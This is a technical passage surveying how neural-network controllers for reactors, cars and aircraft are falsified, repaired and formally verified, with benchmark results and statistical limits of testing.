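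Shi and colleagues compared the two tools on eight systems, including a pendulum, a quadcopter and platoons of four and eight cars. Synthify found a violation in every trial, while Ψ-TaLiRo, using simulated annealing, found one in 54.5% of trials on average. Ψ-TaLiRo's success rate was at least 96% on four of the systems, 42% on the four-car platoon and zero on the other three. On the five systems where both tools found violations, Synthify finished 50 trials 5.6 times as fast on average. It was 18 times as fast on the four-car platoon and, on average, about three times as fast on the other four.

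Building the program took only about 9 seconds and correcting it 1.4 seconds, out of 97 seconds for 50 trials. The time saved depends on how slow the network is compared with the plant simulation. In the road-following example, the network took 79% of the baseline's running time. The saving would be much smaller for a detailed reactor model that takes minutes to simulate.

However, speed does not explain all of the gain. Without the imitation step, the success rate fell to 51.7%, even though each trial allowed the same number of annealing steps. Perhaps a linear controller makes the score change more smoothly, which would suit annealing.

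The program imitates the network only roughly. Its commands differed from the network's by an average of 19% of their range, which Shi and colleagues consider small. For coolant between 273 and 322 K, that would be about 9 K, enough to decide whether a tank overheats, so the check against the real network is essential. The choice of systems favours the method, because Shi and colleagues started with 15 and left out seven in which earlier experiments had found no violations. Those seven are more like the learned reactor controllers, for which nobody knows whether a violation exists.

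### A map of the closed loop

Mosaic builds a simplified model of the whole closed loop, controller and plant together. It first simulates 20,000 random inputs and records the states, commands and robustness values. A standard statistical method compresses each state to three numbers, and Mosaic divides the range of each number into ten intervals, which gives a grid of up to 1,000 cells. From the recordings, it estimates how likely the system is to move from cell $s$ to cell $s'$ under command $a$:

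$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{\text{recorded moves from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } a}{\text{all recorded moves from } s \text{ under } a}$$

The result is a Markov decision process, a model with a finite set of states and known probabilities of moving between them. Mosaic labels a cell unsafe if any recorded state in it had a negative robustness value. If the values within a cell vary too much, a trained classifier divides it into a safe part and an unsafe part.

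During the search, a probabilistic model checker calculates the chance of reaching an unsafe cell within ten steps of the state that an input produces at second five. If the chance exceeds 80%, the input joins a queue for local search. The rest of the loop resembles FalsifAI's, but uses this prediction instead of neuron coverage.

Xie and colleagues tested nine learned controllers for cruise control, the fuel system and the reactor. They compared Mosaic with random inputs, with CMA-ES in the tool Breach, and with a version of Mosaic that fills its queue at random instead of consulting the model. Mosaic did best on 13 of 16 problems. Adding up their results for cruise control and for the fuel system's main requirement gives these numbers of successful trials:

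| Controllers | Trials | Random | Breach | Mosaic, random queue | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cruise controllers from reinforcement learning | 180 | 17 | 61 | 56 | 77 |
| Two other neural cruise controllers | 120 | 7 | 25 | 56 | 67 |
| Two neural fuel controllers | 60 | 14 | 13 | 29 | 27 |

Mosaic succeeded in 171 trials, the version with the random queue in 141, and Breach in 99. More than half of Mosaic's gain over Breach therefore came from restarting the local search in new places, without help from the model. The figures in the first row may be unreliable, because the published results list three identical pairs of mean time and simulation count for different methods and requirements, which looks like a copying error. In the other two rows, the model adds only 9 successes to the 85 that random restarts achieved.

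The comparison also leaves out the 20,000 simulations that Mosaic needs before it starts. At the simulation times that Xie and colleagues report, these would take about 19 to 24 hours for the reactor and up to 36 days for a fuel controller on a single machine. The runs may already contain counterexamples, so an engineer should check them before building a model from them. The cruise-control distance requirement, for example, covers the entire run, so a cell can be labelled unsafe only if one of the random runs has already violated the requirement. The model can also be used to monitor the controller during operation, which may justify the simulation time.

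### Does covering more neurons find more faults?

FalsifAI is based on the assumption that unfamiliar activity inside a network is more likely to lead to a failure. Its developers report that the method and its coverage criteria were effective in a large-scale evaluation. Xie and colleagues also cite work by Al-Nima and colleagues, who used neuron coverage with a genetic algorithm to make learned driving controllers more robust.

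The main evidence against plain neuron coverage is that it is too easy to satisfy. A few ordinary inputs from the training data can activate every neuron in a network. After that, the measure can no longer guide a search, although the testers may not have tried anything dangerous. If one neuron in the tank's network becomes active above 350 K, a run that reaches 355 K covers it just as well as one that reaches 379 K.

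Supporters of coverage reply that the criterion should be finer, and researchers have proposed criteria that track how neurons in one layer influence those in the next. The time-aware criteria are also finer, and they suit controllers because a controller's mistakes can build up over many steps. But a very demanding criterion can become impractical to satisfy, and even a good one measures how varied the tests are, which is only loosely related to danger. A network can fail while its neurons show a familiar pattern of activity, because the plant is in an unusual state.

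Mosaic's random-queue experiment suggests testing whether neuron coverage helps with a given controller by comparing the coverage-guided search with one that has the same queue and budget but fills the queue at random. A better result than Breach would not prove that coverage helped, because a coverage-guided search also restarts from many places. Part of the benefit of the AI-aware testing that Song and colleagues called for may come from these extra restarts.

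### Tracing a failure to its cause

A counterexample proves that the closed loop can fail, but it does not locate the mistake. Some repair methods look for the weights that contributed most to a wrong output and change them. This works best when the right output is known, as when a network misclassifies a photograph. For the tank, nobody knows which coolant temperature would have been right at each moment, and the decisive error may have occurred an hour before the limit was crossed.

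*AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) therefore locates the fault in time instead of in the network. It first finds the violation episode, the stretch of the run in which the requirement fails. A correction must begin by the start of this episode, or part of the violation would remain. It must end by the end of the episode, because later commands cannot change what has already happened. The method assumes that different commands could have prevented the failure, which is not the case if, for example, the car ahead brakes so hard that no controller could keep a safe distance.

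AutoRepair then searches for a patch, a short command signal that replaces the network's commands. A patch consists of a start time, an end time and four values in between. A genetic algorithm looks for patches that satisfy the requirement while changing the original commands as little as possible. AutoRepair reruns the simulation with the patch, returns control to the network when the patch ends, and repeats the procedure if a new violation appears later in the run. Finally, it adds the corrected states and commands to the training data and retrains the network.

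### Repairs that make things worse

The search usually offers several patches, and Lyu and colleagues tried three ways of choosing one. MinSat takes the patch that only just satisfies the requirement, Similar takes the one closest to the original commands, and Random takes any patch that works. They repaired two controllers each for cruise control, the fuel system and the water tank, using 10,000 runs per controller. These are the shares of safe runs on 1,000 separate test inputs:

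| Controller | Before | MinSat | Similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4% | 76.0% | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1% | 96.7% | 81.9% | 72.3% |
| Fuel system 1 | 85.4% | 83.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% |
| Fuel system 2 | 85.5% | 91.9% | 81.5% | 90.3% |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0% | 85.8% | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7% | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.1% |

The controller became safer in 12 of the 18 cases, sometimes by a wide margin, and less safe in the other six. The worst result was for the first cruise controller with MinSat, where failures rose from 26 to 240, so at least 214 test runs that had met the requirement before the repair violated it afterwards. Lyu and colleagues suggest that poor retraining may be to blame and advise trying other settings. They do not count newly broken runs, which can occur even when total failures fall. For example, MinSat cut the second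 cruise controller's failures from 159 to 33, but some of those 33 may have been new.

None of the three ways of choosing patches is reliably best, so an engineer would have to try them all. For each of the six controllers, the one that did best on the 10,000 retraining inputs also did best on the test inputs, so an engineer can use the retraining inputs to choose and keep the test inputs for an independent check.

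Repair is slow because every unsafe run needs its own search. Each search took 3 to 11 minutes, and the second cruise controller had 1,800 unsafe runs, which adds up to more than 11 days of computing. The repaired controllers mostly performed as well as before in other respects, such as distance travelled, though the second fuel controller held its target ratio less accurately.

### Retraining or training from the formula

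Retraining needs examples of correct behaviour. AutoRepair finds them by search, but Lyu and colleagues also describe a method that takes them from a controller assumed to be safe. For the reactor, this could be a well-tuned MPC controller. With either method, the network learns only from failures already found, and retraining can make it worse at things it already did well.

The alternative is to train the network against the STL formula from the start. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, explain that the obvious reward, the robustness value, causes trouble because it depends on the history of the run, while standard reinforcement learning assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the next decision.

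Suppose the tank must return below 370 K within half an hour whenever it exceeds that temperature. At 372 K, the right command depends on whether the tank has been too hot for one minute or for 29, but the thermometer reading is the same in both cases. The training program could give the network the whole history as input, but the history becomes too large to handle when a requirement covers a long period. Other researchers avoid the problem by allowing only simple formulas.

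Bozkurt and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton, a diagram of stages with a clock, which keeps only the information needed to check the requirement. In this example, it would record that the tank is too hot and for how long. The network receives this information along with the plant's state, and the automaton also determines the reward. They report that in several simulated experiments, their controllers learned faster and satisfied long requirements more often than controllers trained on robustness values. They also state that a controller earning the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

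That guarantee has limits. A controller that falls slightly short of the maximum can still fail, and the probability applies only to the disturbances in the training environment. The method checks the plant only at separate moments, so it can miss a short spike between them. Engineers would still have to search for counterexamples and read the formula critically, because any gap in it, such as the missing temperature limit in the benchmark's reactor formula, would now affect both training and testing.

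Training from the formula is more direct for a new controller with a well-understood requirement, but retraining is more practical for an existing controller with a few known failures because it keeps most of the earlier work.

An, Stankovic and Ma (2026) repair the data instead of the network. In *LOGIC-DIFF*, they use STL rules to correct sensor readings distorted by an attack or a fault, and then to refine the resulting forecast. They tested the method on forecasting models, using data that included traffic, air quality and drones. Using it on a controller would require carefully chosen rules. If the rule for the tank's thermometer were "at most 380 K", the correction would change a true reading of 385 K to 380 K and hide the overheating from the network.

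### One repair cycle for the reactor

The numbers in this example are also invented. A search finds that the tank reaches 382 K when the feed warms up at hour 10. The violation episode lasts from hour 12.2 to hour 12.6, while the temperature is above 380 K. The engineer searches for a patch that starts before hour 12.2 and ends by hour 12.6, and finds that making the coolant 4 K colder from hour 11.5 to hour 12.4 keeps the peak at 379 K.

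The engineer then reruns all 30 hours, because the patch can cause trouble later. Colder coolant slows the reaction and leaves more of chemical A in the tank. When the temperature rises again, this extra A can react and release heat. The extra A also moves the concentration away from its target, so the engineer has to score the run against the whole requirement, including the concentration limit from hour 25 to hour 30.

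If the patched run passes, the engineer adds its states and commands to the training data, along with many ordinary runs that the network already handles well. Leaving those out would risk the kind of damage seen in the first cruise controller. After retraining, the engineer replays the original counterexample. The network should at least pass this test, since it was just trained on the corrected run.

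The more informative test runs the old and the new network on 1,000 fresh inputs that played no part in the search or the retraining:

| | New network passes | New network fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old network passes | 965 | 5 |
| Old network fails | 22 | 8 |

The pass rate has risen from 97.0% to 98.7%, but the repair has broken five runs that used to be safe. These five and the eight remaining failures become the counterexamples for the next round, which needs a fresh set of inputs because the first set has now influenced the training.

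Once failures become rare, the engineer should repeat the search on the retrained network, since its weak points may have moved. If each round of retraining creates as many failures as it removes, more retraining is unlikely to help. The engineer may then need a larger network, a different reward or a narrower operating domain, for example one that excludes feed above a certain temperature and leaves it to the conventional controller.

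## Proving a requirement instead of testing it

After several rounds of repair, a search may find no more failures in the tank's network. Only a proof can rule out further failures, and the proof holds only for the stated range of conditions and the equations that model the tank.

Some proofs concern the network alone. For example, an engineer might prove that the network commands coolant below 280 K whenever the thermometer reads more than 375 K. That takes one pass through the network and no model of the tank. But coolant just below 280 K may still be too warm, or arrive too late, so this result does not prove that the tank stays below 380 K. A closed-loop proof has to cover the network and the tank together for all 30 hours.

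### What Reluplex proved about aircraft networks

The best-known test case for network proofs is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers originally stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers trained 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes, to imitate the table. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

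Each network has 300 ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. If we fix which units receive positive numbers, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But 300 units allow $2^{300}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{90}$. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies the exponential growth in combinations as the main obstacle for earlier solvers.

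*Reluplex* (2017) introduces a solver that postpones these choices. It looks for an input that violates the requirement, first ignoring the ReLUs and then correcting any unit whose input and output don't match the ReLU function. It splits the problem into two cases only after correcting the same unit five times. It also calculates bounds on the units' values as it goes, so it doesn't need to split on a unit whose input must be positive. After splitting on about 10% of the units, the solver could often settle the rest this way.

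The main results were as follows:

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold (low scores are good) | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours for the 41 |
| Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | 1 proved, 35 refuted | 23 hours |
| Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 each | all proved | 11 hours |
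| Intruder near and coming from the left: strong right turn | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation, last advice "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | refuted | 11 hours |

Three other requirements, each for a single network, also held. The 35 refutations were harmless, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice and the requirement had not allowed for that. The refutation in the last row revealed a real fault. The network's advice did not match the original table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

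None of these results proves that the aircraft avoid each other. A strong right turn is sensible when an intruder comes from the left, but whether it prevents a collision depends on the speeds, the distance and the advice that follows.

### Reachability analysis, one step at a time

Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach. It repeats four operations:

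1. Take a set that contains every possible current state.
2. Compute a set that contains every command the controller can give in those states.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant can reach under those commands before the next one.
4. If the new set overlaps the unsafe region, stop without a proof. Otherwise, go back to line 1 with the new set.

If the loop gets to the end of the required time window without an overlap, it has proved the requirement.

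A plant whose state is a single number $x$ is enough to show the main difficulty. The controller's command is $u = -2x$, the next state is $x + 0.1u$, and $x$ starts between 0.8 and 1.0. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, keeps only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. The command lies between −2.0 and −1.6, so $0.1u$ lies between −0.20 and −0.16. Adding the lowest values of $x$ and $0.1u$ gives a lower bound of $0.8 - 0.20 = 0.60$ for the next state, and adding the highest values gives an upper bound of $1.0 - 0.16 = 0.84$.

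The true range is narrower, from 0.64 to 0.80, because substituting the command into the equation gives $x - 0.2x = 0.8x$. Interval arithmetic overestimates the range because it treats $x$ and $u$ as independent. To reach 0.84, $x$ would have to be 1.0 while the command was −1.6, which the controller gives only when $x$ is 0.8.

Because each step starts from the previous step's overestimate, the excess grows:

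| Steps | Interval arithmetic | True range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 to 0.84 | 0.64 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.05 to 0.54 | 0.26 to 0.33 |
| 10 | −0.52 to 0.72 | 0.086 to 0.107 |
| 20 | −3.82 to 3.84 | 0.009 to 0.012 |

The true range shrinks by 20% per step while the computed one widens by 20%. If the requirement is that $x$ never exceeds 1, the proof fails at step 13, although the real state is close to zero by then. The correct answer is "unknown" rather than "unsafe", because the computed range may overlap the unsafe region only in states that the plant can't reach.

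One remedy is to split the starting range and analyse each part separately. In this example, halving the range halves the computed width, but the width still grows by 20% per step, so each halving gains only about four steps. Splitting also takes more computation when there are more state variables. Halving the range of each of 12 variables produces 4,096 separate problems.

A better remedy is to keep the link between state and command. Write the starting state as $x = 0.9 + 0.1\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The command is then $-1.8 - 0.2\alpha$, and the next state is

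$$0.9 + 0.1\alpha + 0.1(-1.8 - 0.2\alpha) = 0.72 + 0.08\alpha$$

This gives exactly 0.64 to 0.80, and later steps are also exact. A set described by several such shared unknowns is a zonotope. Polynomial zonotopes also allow powers and products of the unknowns, so they can follow curved shapes. Taylor models combine a polynomial with a small interval that covers the remaining error.

These sets are not exact for a neural network, because a ReLU's output has a kink at zero. If a unit's input $z$ lies between −1 and 1, its output lies between $0.5z$ and $0.5z + 0.5$. The tool can therefore replace the unit's output with $0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25\beta$, where $\beta$ is a new unknown between −1 and 1. Every unit whose input could be negative or positive adds some slack at every step. The excess still accumulates, but usually far more slowly than with plain intervals.

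### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety without following the runs step by step. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

- $B \le 0$ for every starting state;
- $B > 0$ for every unsafe state;
- whenever $B \le 0$ now, $B \le 0$ at the next step, whatever disturbance occurs within the stated limits.

Every run starts with $B$ at or below zero and no step can take it above zero, so no run can reach an unsafe state. In the small example, where every $x$ above 1 is unsafe, $B(x) = x^2 - 1$ works. $B$ is at most zero between 0.8 and 1.0 and positive above 1. At the next state, $B$ equals $0.64x^2 - 1$, which is never larger than $x^2 - 1$. These checks prove the requirement for an unlimited number of steps, whereas interval arithmetic could not prove it beyond the twelfth step.

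Finding a suitable $B$ is the hard part. For the tank, it can't depend on temperature alone, because a tank at 370 K will cool down if little of chemical A is left but may keep heating, even with the coldest coolant, if there is a lot. The highest temperature the boundary allows must therefore fall as the concentration of A rises. An optimiser or a second neural network can propose such a boundary, but the engineer must then prove that the third condition holds for every state inside it, taking into account how the learned controller responds there. If nobody finds a working $B$, the requirement is neither proved nor disproved.

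### From sensible advice to avoiding collisions

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, applied reachability analysis to two systems modelled on early versions of the ACAS X family. VerticalCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a network verifier to find every piece of advice the networks could give in each cell. They then computed which cells the aircraft could reach one second later.

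Both systems passed. The network analysis took 5.5 processor-hours for VerticalCAS's 653,600 cells and 227 processor-hours for HorizontalCAS's 74 million. In both cases, the set of reachable cells eventually stopped changing. No run can leave that set, so the proof extends to unlimited time, as it would with a barrier certificate.

These proofs depend on how the pilot and the intruder behave. VerticalCAS stayed safe when the pilot's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared, but at 6 the proof failed. With a three-second pilot delay, collisions became reachable because the networks kept reversing their advice while the pilot was still following the earlier advice. A rule blocking a second reversal solved this. HorizontalCAS was more fragile. The proof held only for fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second and failed when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed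 position errors of up to 5% of the distance.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the 45 prototype networks themselves, over the full range of speeds. They divided all collision states into about 1.27 million parts and worked backwards from each, computing which states one second earlier could lead to it. To simplify this, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The network then has only finitely many possible inputs, so the program can run it on each one.

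The method usually took less than a minute to find a path from beyond sensor range to a collision. When Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still collided. They had assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience and an intruder that flies straight ahead, so sensor errors, slow responses and intruder turns could not have caused the collisions. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind when the system turned it back into that path. A network can therefore give sensible advice in the situations that Reluplex checked and still cause a collision.

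Random simulation finds some of these collisions but misses the most extreme ones. The original safety evaluation of the networks used 1.5 million simulated encounters. Bak and Tran ran a hundred batches of that size with random starting states. With both aircraft at the same altitude, each batch contained 17 collisions on average. The protected aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in these collisions, whereas the backward method found a collision in which it flew at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches contained no collisions.

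They also proved that the rounded system avoids every collision in part of the operating range, when the protected aircraft flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. They found a real collision at a speed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second.

The proof applies to the networks with rounded inputs, so engineers who want to rely on it would have to build the rounding into the aircraft. It also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone in half a second, so a collision could happen between two checks. Bak and Tran note that known methods could extend the analysis to continuous time.

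### Rounding errors

Most proofs about neural networks treat the weights and sums as exact numbers, but a computer rounds them, and the result can depend on the order of operations. In ordinary double precision, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. Different chips and software libraries add the same numbers in different orders.

Rounding can affect the prover as well as the network. *Reluplex* acknowledges that its solver uses rounded arithmetic for speed, and that its safeguards increase confidence but do not guarantee that every "proved" result is true. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, found that careful rounding inside the prover is not enough, because the prover still analyses the ideal network rather than the one that runs on the device. They fooled every verifier they tested by building networks with a hidden switch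 that detects the precision or the order of additions and then changes the output.

They planted these switches in networks that classify inputs and did not examine ACAS Xu, so their result doesn't overturn any proof about it. In an honestly trained controller, rounding normally changes the output very little. A proof that the tank stays below 377 K would probably still hold despite such changes, while one that barely establishes a bound of 380 K might not. The risk is greater with a network from a supplier the engineer has no reason to trust.

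One response is to verify the program that will run on the device, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) studies general software verifiers for this, after earlier attempts had mixed results. Another response is to use fixed-point arithmetic. Szász and colleagues point out that engineers can bound its rounding error in advance.

### A camera on the wing

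The networks described so far receive only a handful of numbers, but TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway, uses images from a camera on the right wing. A neural network estimates from each image how far the aircraft is from the centreline and which way it points, and a hand-written controller steers accordingly. To prove that the aircraft stays near the centreline, engineers would need an equation describing every image the camera could produce in any light or weather, and nobody has a usable one.

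In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) tested TaxiNet in simulation. Their toolkit, VerifAI, varied the aircraft's starting position and direction, the clouds, the rain and the time of day in the flight simulator X-Plane. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run.

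In about 4,000 random runs, the network managed this only 55% of the time. Plotting the scores against each condition showed several causes. The network did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also steered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings.

Fremont and colleagues traced the poor results on clear afternoons to the aircraft's own shadow, which entered the picture shortly after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the afternoon problems disappeared. When they gave the steering controller the true position instead of the network's estimate, it passed every test it had previously failed, so the fault lay in the network.

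They then retrained the network on new images, without increasing their number:

| Version | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Retrained with extra scenes from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds but did not fix the problem at the crossing. Extra scenes of the crossing helped, but the aircraft still usually strayed several metres there, and it performed worse on the rest of the runway. In another experiment, adding only images of the crossing to the random training set reduced the success rate from 82% to 73%. Fremont and colleagues say that a 14% failure rate is not good enough for a safety-critical system, though Boeing never intended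 this prototype for use.

A proof could still cover part of such a system. Engineers could assume that the network's position estimate is never wrong by more than, say, half a metre, and prove that the steering controller then keeps the aircraft near the centreline. They would need testing to support the half-metre assumption.

### The 2026 contest for closed-loop proofs

ARCH-COMP, the yearly event that includes the falsification contest, has a separate category for proofs about plants with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents results from four tools on 12 benchmarks. The plants have between 2 and 12 state variables, and the networks have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers.

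The table shows how many seconds three of the tools needed for a proof. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for the network, and the other two use Taylor models for the plant. "No proof" includes cases without a reported result.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
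| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | 4 | 1 s | no proof | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Robot navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | no proof |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | no proof | no proof | no proof |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | smaller set only (227.2) | no proof | no proof |

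The number of state variables is a poor guide to difficulty, since CORA handled the 12-variable quadrotor in half a minute but could not handle the four-variable docking spacecraft. The tools can also refute a requirement. All three tools found a violation for a 12-variable airplane within 7 seconds.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the docking failures to the requirement, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the spacecraft's distance from the target. The starting set also leaves almost no margin. At its worst corner, the speed is 0.396 and the limit is 0.403, so a slight overestimate is enough to make the proof fail. JuliaReach succeeded after halving the range of starting speeds.

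The cart's controller gives a new command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in 10 seconds, and each one can add to the overestimate. CORA obtained its proof only by reducing the starting range of each of the four variables to 40% of its original width, which leaves less than 3% of the original set of starting states.

The two navigation rows suggest that engineers can make a network easier to verify by training it on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified the robust version, which was trained this way, about 180 times as fast as the other. Otherwise progress has been slow. The list of solved problems barely changed from 2025, although JuliaReach cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14.

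The cruise-control proof also covers much less than its name suggests. It applies to five seconds in which the car ahead brakes in one fixed way. The searches that found failures in all four cruise controllers in the nine-system benchmark could vary the lead car's driving for 50 seconds. The proof and the searches also used different networks and starting conditions.

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network updates its command continuously, while the benchmarks specify a new command at fixed intervals. For the single pendulum, the other three tools proved the requirement, but immrax found a violation. Only the assumed timing differed, so a verification result can depend on how the system is modeled.

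### When a proof is worth its cost

Proofs need equations, which many industrial simulators don't provide. A compiled program or a Simulink model with hundreds of blocks produces a run for any input, but a reachability tool can't use it to compute how a whole set of states evolves. The engineer can fit a simpler model and prove the requirement for that, but then has to account for the difference between the model and the simulator. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) also lists scalability and the limited range of properties that tools can express as current challenges in network verification.

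The tank looks like a reasonable candidate for a proof because it has two state variables and known equations. If its network gives a command every half hour, a 30-hour run has 60 commands, compared with 50 for the quadrotor and 500 for the cart. However, the changing feed and the steep effect of temperature on the reaction would make the sets grow faster. None of the 12 contest benchmarks is a chemical reactor, so an engineer would have to attempt the proof to find out whether it works.

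Falsification still comes first, and CORA simulates random runs on most benchmarks before it attempts a proof. If falsification finds no violation and the full proof fails, the engineer can shrink the set until a proof succeeds, as Bak and Tran did with airspeed. The engineer can then limit the network's operating domain to the smaller set.

The total time spent on proofs also depends on how often the network changes, because each retraining invalidates the proof. If the tank's proof takes four minutes, the engineer can repeat it after every repair to the network. A proof that takes a week makes sense only for a version that is otherwise ready for release, and only if an overheated tank would do enough harm to justify the wait.

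## How much a set of passed tests proves

Many controllers are never proved to meet their requirements, and the main evidence for them is a number of simulations in which nothing went wrong. How much an engineer can infer about the failure rate from that number depends on how the inputs were picked.

### The rule of three

Suppose the tank overheats in a share $p$ of all runs under normal operating conditions. If an engineer draws $n$ runs independently from those conditions, the chance that all of them pass is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

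$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\,\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is 1%. A bound of one in a million requires about three million runs without a failure.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, all the runs would pass less than one time in 20. The true rate may be far below the bound, since even a controller that never fails gets a bound of 1% after 300 runs.

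In the nine-system study, four cruise controllers each passed 100 random runs, but the searches later found failures in all four. Passing 100 random runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

A single failure among the 300 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6%. If the engineer then repairs the network, the other 299 runs no longer count, because the repaired network is a different controller. The engineer has to start testing again with fresh inputs. The runs also have to be independent, so cutting one 30-hour simulation into 30 pieces doesn't produce 30 tests.

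Safety targets are usually far stricter than 1%. Under aviation guidance for large passenger aircraft, a catastrophic failure should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. IEC 61508, a standard that the process industry draws on, has four safety levels. For safety functions that work continuously, the third level allows less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing this for the tank would take a million 30-hour runs without such a failure. A simulator that needs one second per run would finish them in 12 days, but a hardware-in-the-loop rig, which runs in real time, would need more than 3,000 years. A reactor normally has a separate shutdown system, so its controller doesn't have to meet such a target alone.

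### Why a search doesn't count as a random sample

A falsification search chooses each input based on the scores of earlier ones, so its runs are neither independent nor typical of operation. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Part-X* that choosing inputs this way also makes the search fast. They regard the lack of any guarantee after a search that finds no violation as a major obstacle to using falsification in certification.

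Because a search deliberately looks for failures, the rule of three is cautious here, but only if the search looks in the right place. Suppose a search of the tank draws the first ten of its 300 runs at random from the operating conditions, then uses the other 290 on variations of one hot-feed disturbance around hour 10, because the scores there are lowest. For every other kind of disturbance, the engineer has only the first ten runs as evidence, and ten passes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

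The rule of three would be badly misleading for the PPO version of the benchmark's fuel controller. Two searches ran up to 18,000 simulations without finding a violation, which would put an upper bound of 0.017% on the failure rate, yet a third algorithm found a violation in every trial. None of these results gives the true failure rate, because all three algorithms chose their inputs.

Some tools begin with a random sample, which can support a statistical claim even when the search finds no violation. ConBO-LS, for example, draws 100 random points before it starts optimising, according to Khandait and colleagues. If those points follow the distribution of operating conditions and all pass, the probability of failure under those conditions is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

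The engineer can also apply the rule to whole searches instead of single runs. If 30 independent searches all find no violation, the chance that one more search of the same kind finds one is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. This bound applies to each of the four algorithms that found no violation in the learned reactor controllers. It is a good reason to stop repeating the same search, but it does not measure how often the controller fails.

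### The bound depends on the assumed conditions

Even a random sample gives a failure rate only for the distribution it came from. Suppose the feed stays at one temperature during each run, and the tank overheats whenever that temperature is more than 9 K above its usual 298 K. If feed temperatures follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 K, the tank overheats in about 3.4 runs per million. If the standard deviation is 3 K and the controller, tank and formula stay the same, it overheats in 1,350 runs per million, about 400 times as often.

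If an engineer's simulations varied the feed temperature by 2 K but the real feed varied by 3 K, 100,000 runs would probably show no failure, and the engineer could report an upper bound of 0.003% on the failure rate. The true rate would be 45 times that bound.

The measured success rate of TaxiNet, the runway-steering network, depended on how many of its test runs took place in early-morning light. Sampling uniformly from all allowed inputs doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes that every input is equally likely. That assumption is usually unrealistic. In a chemical plant, for example, hot feed and normal feed are rarely equally common.

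### Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

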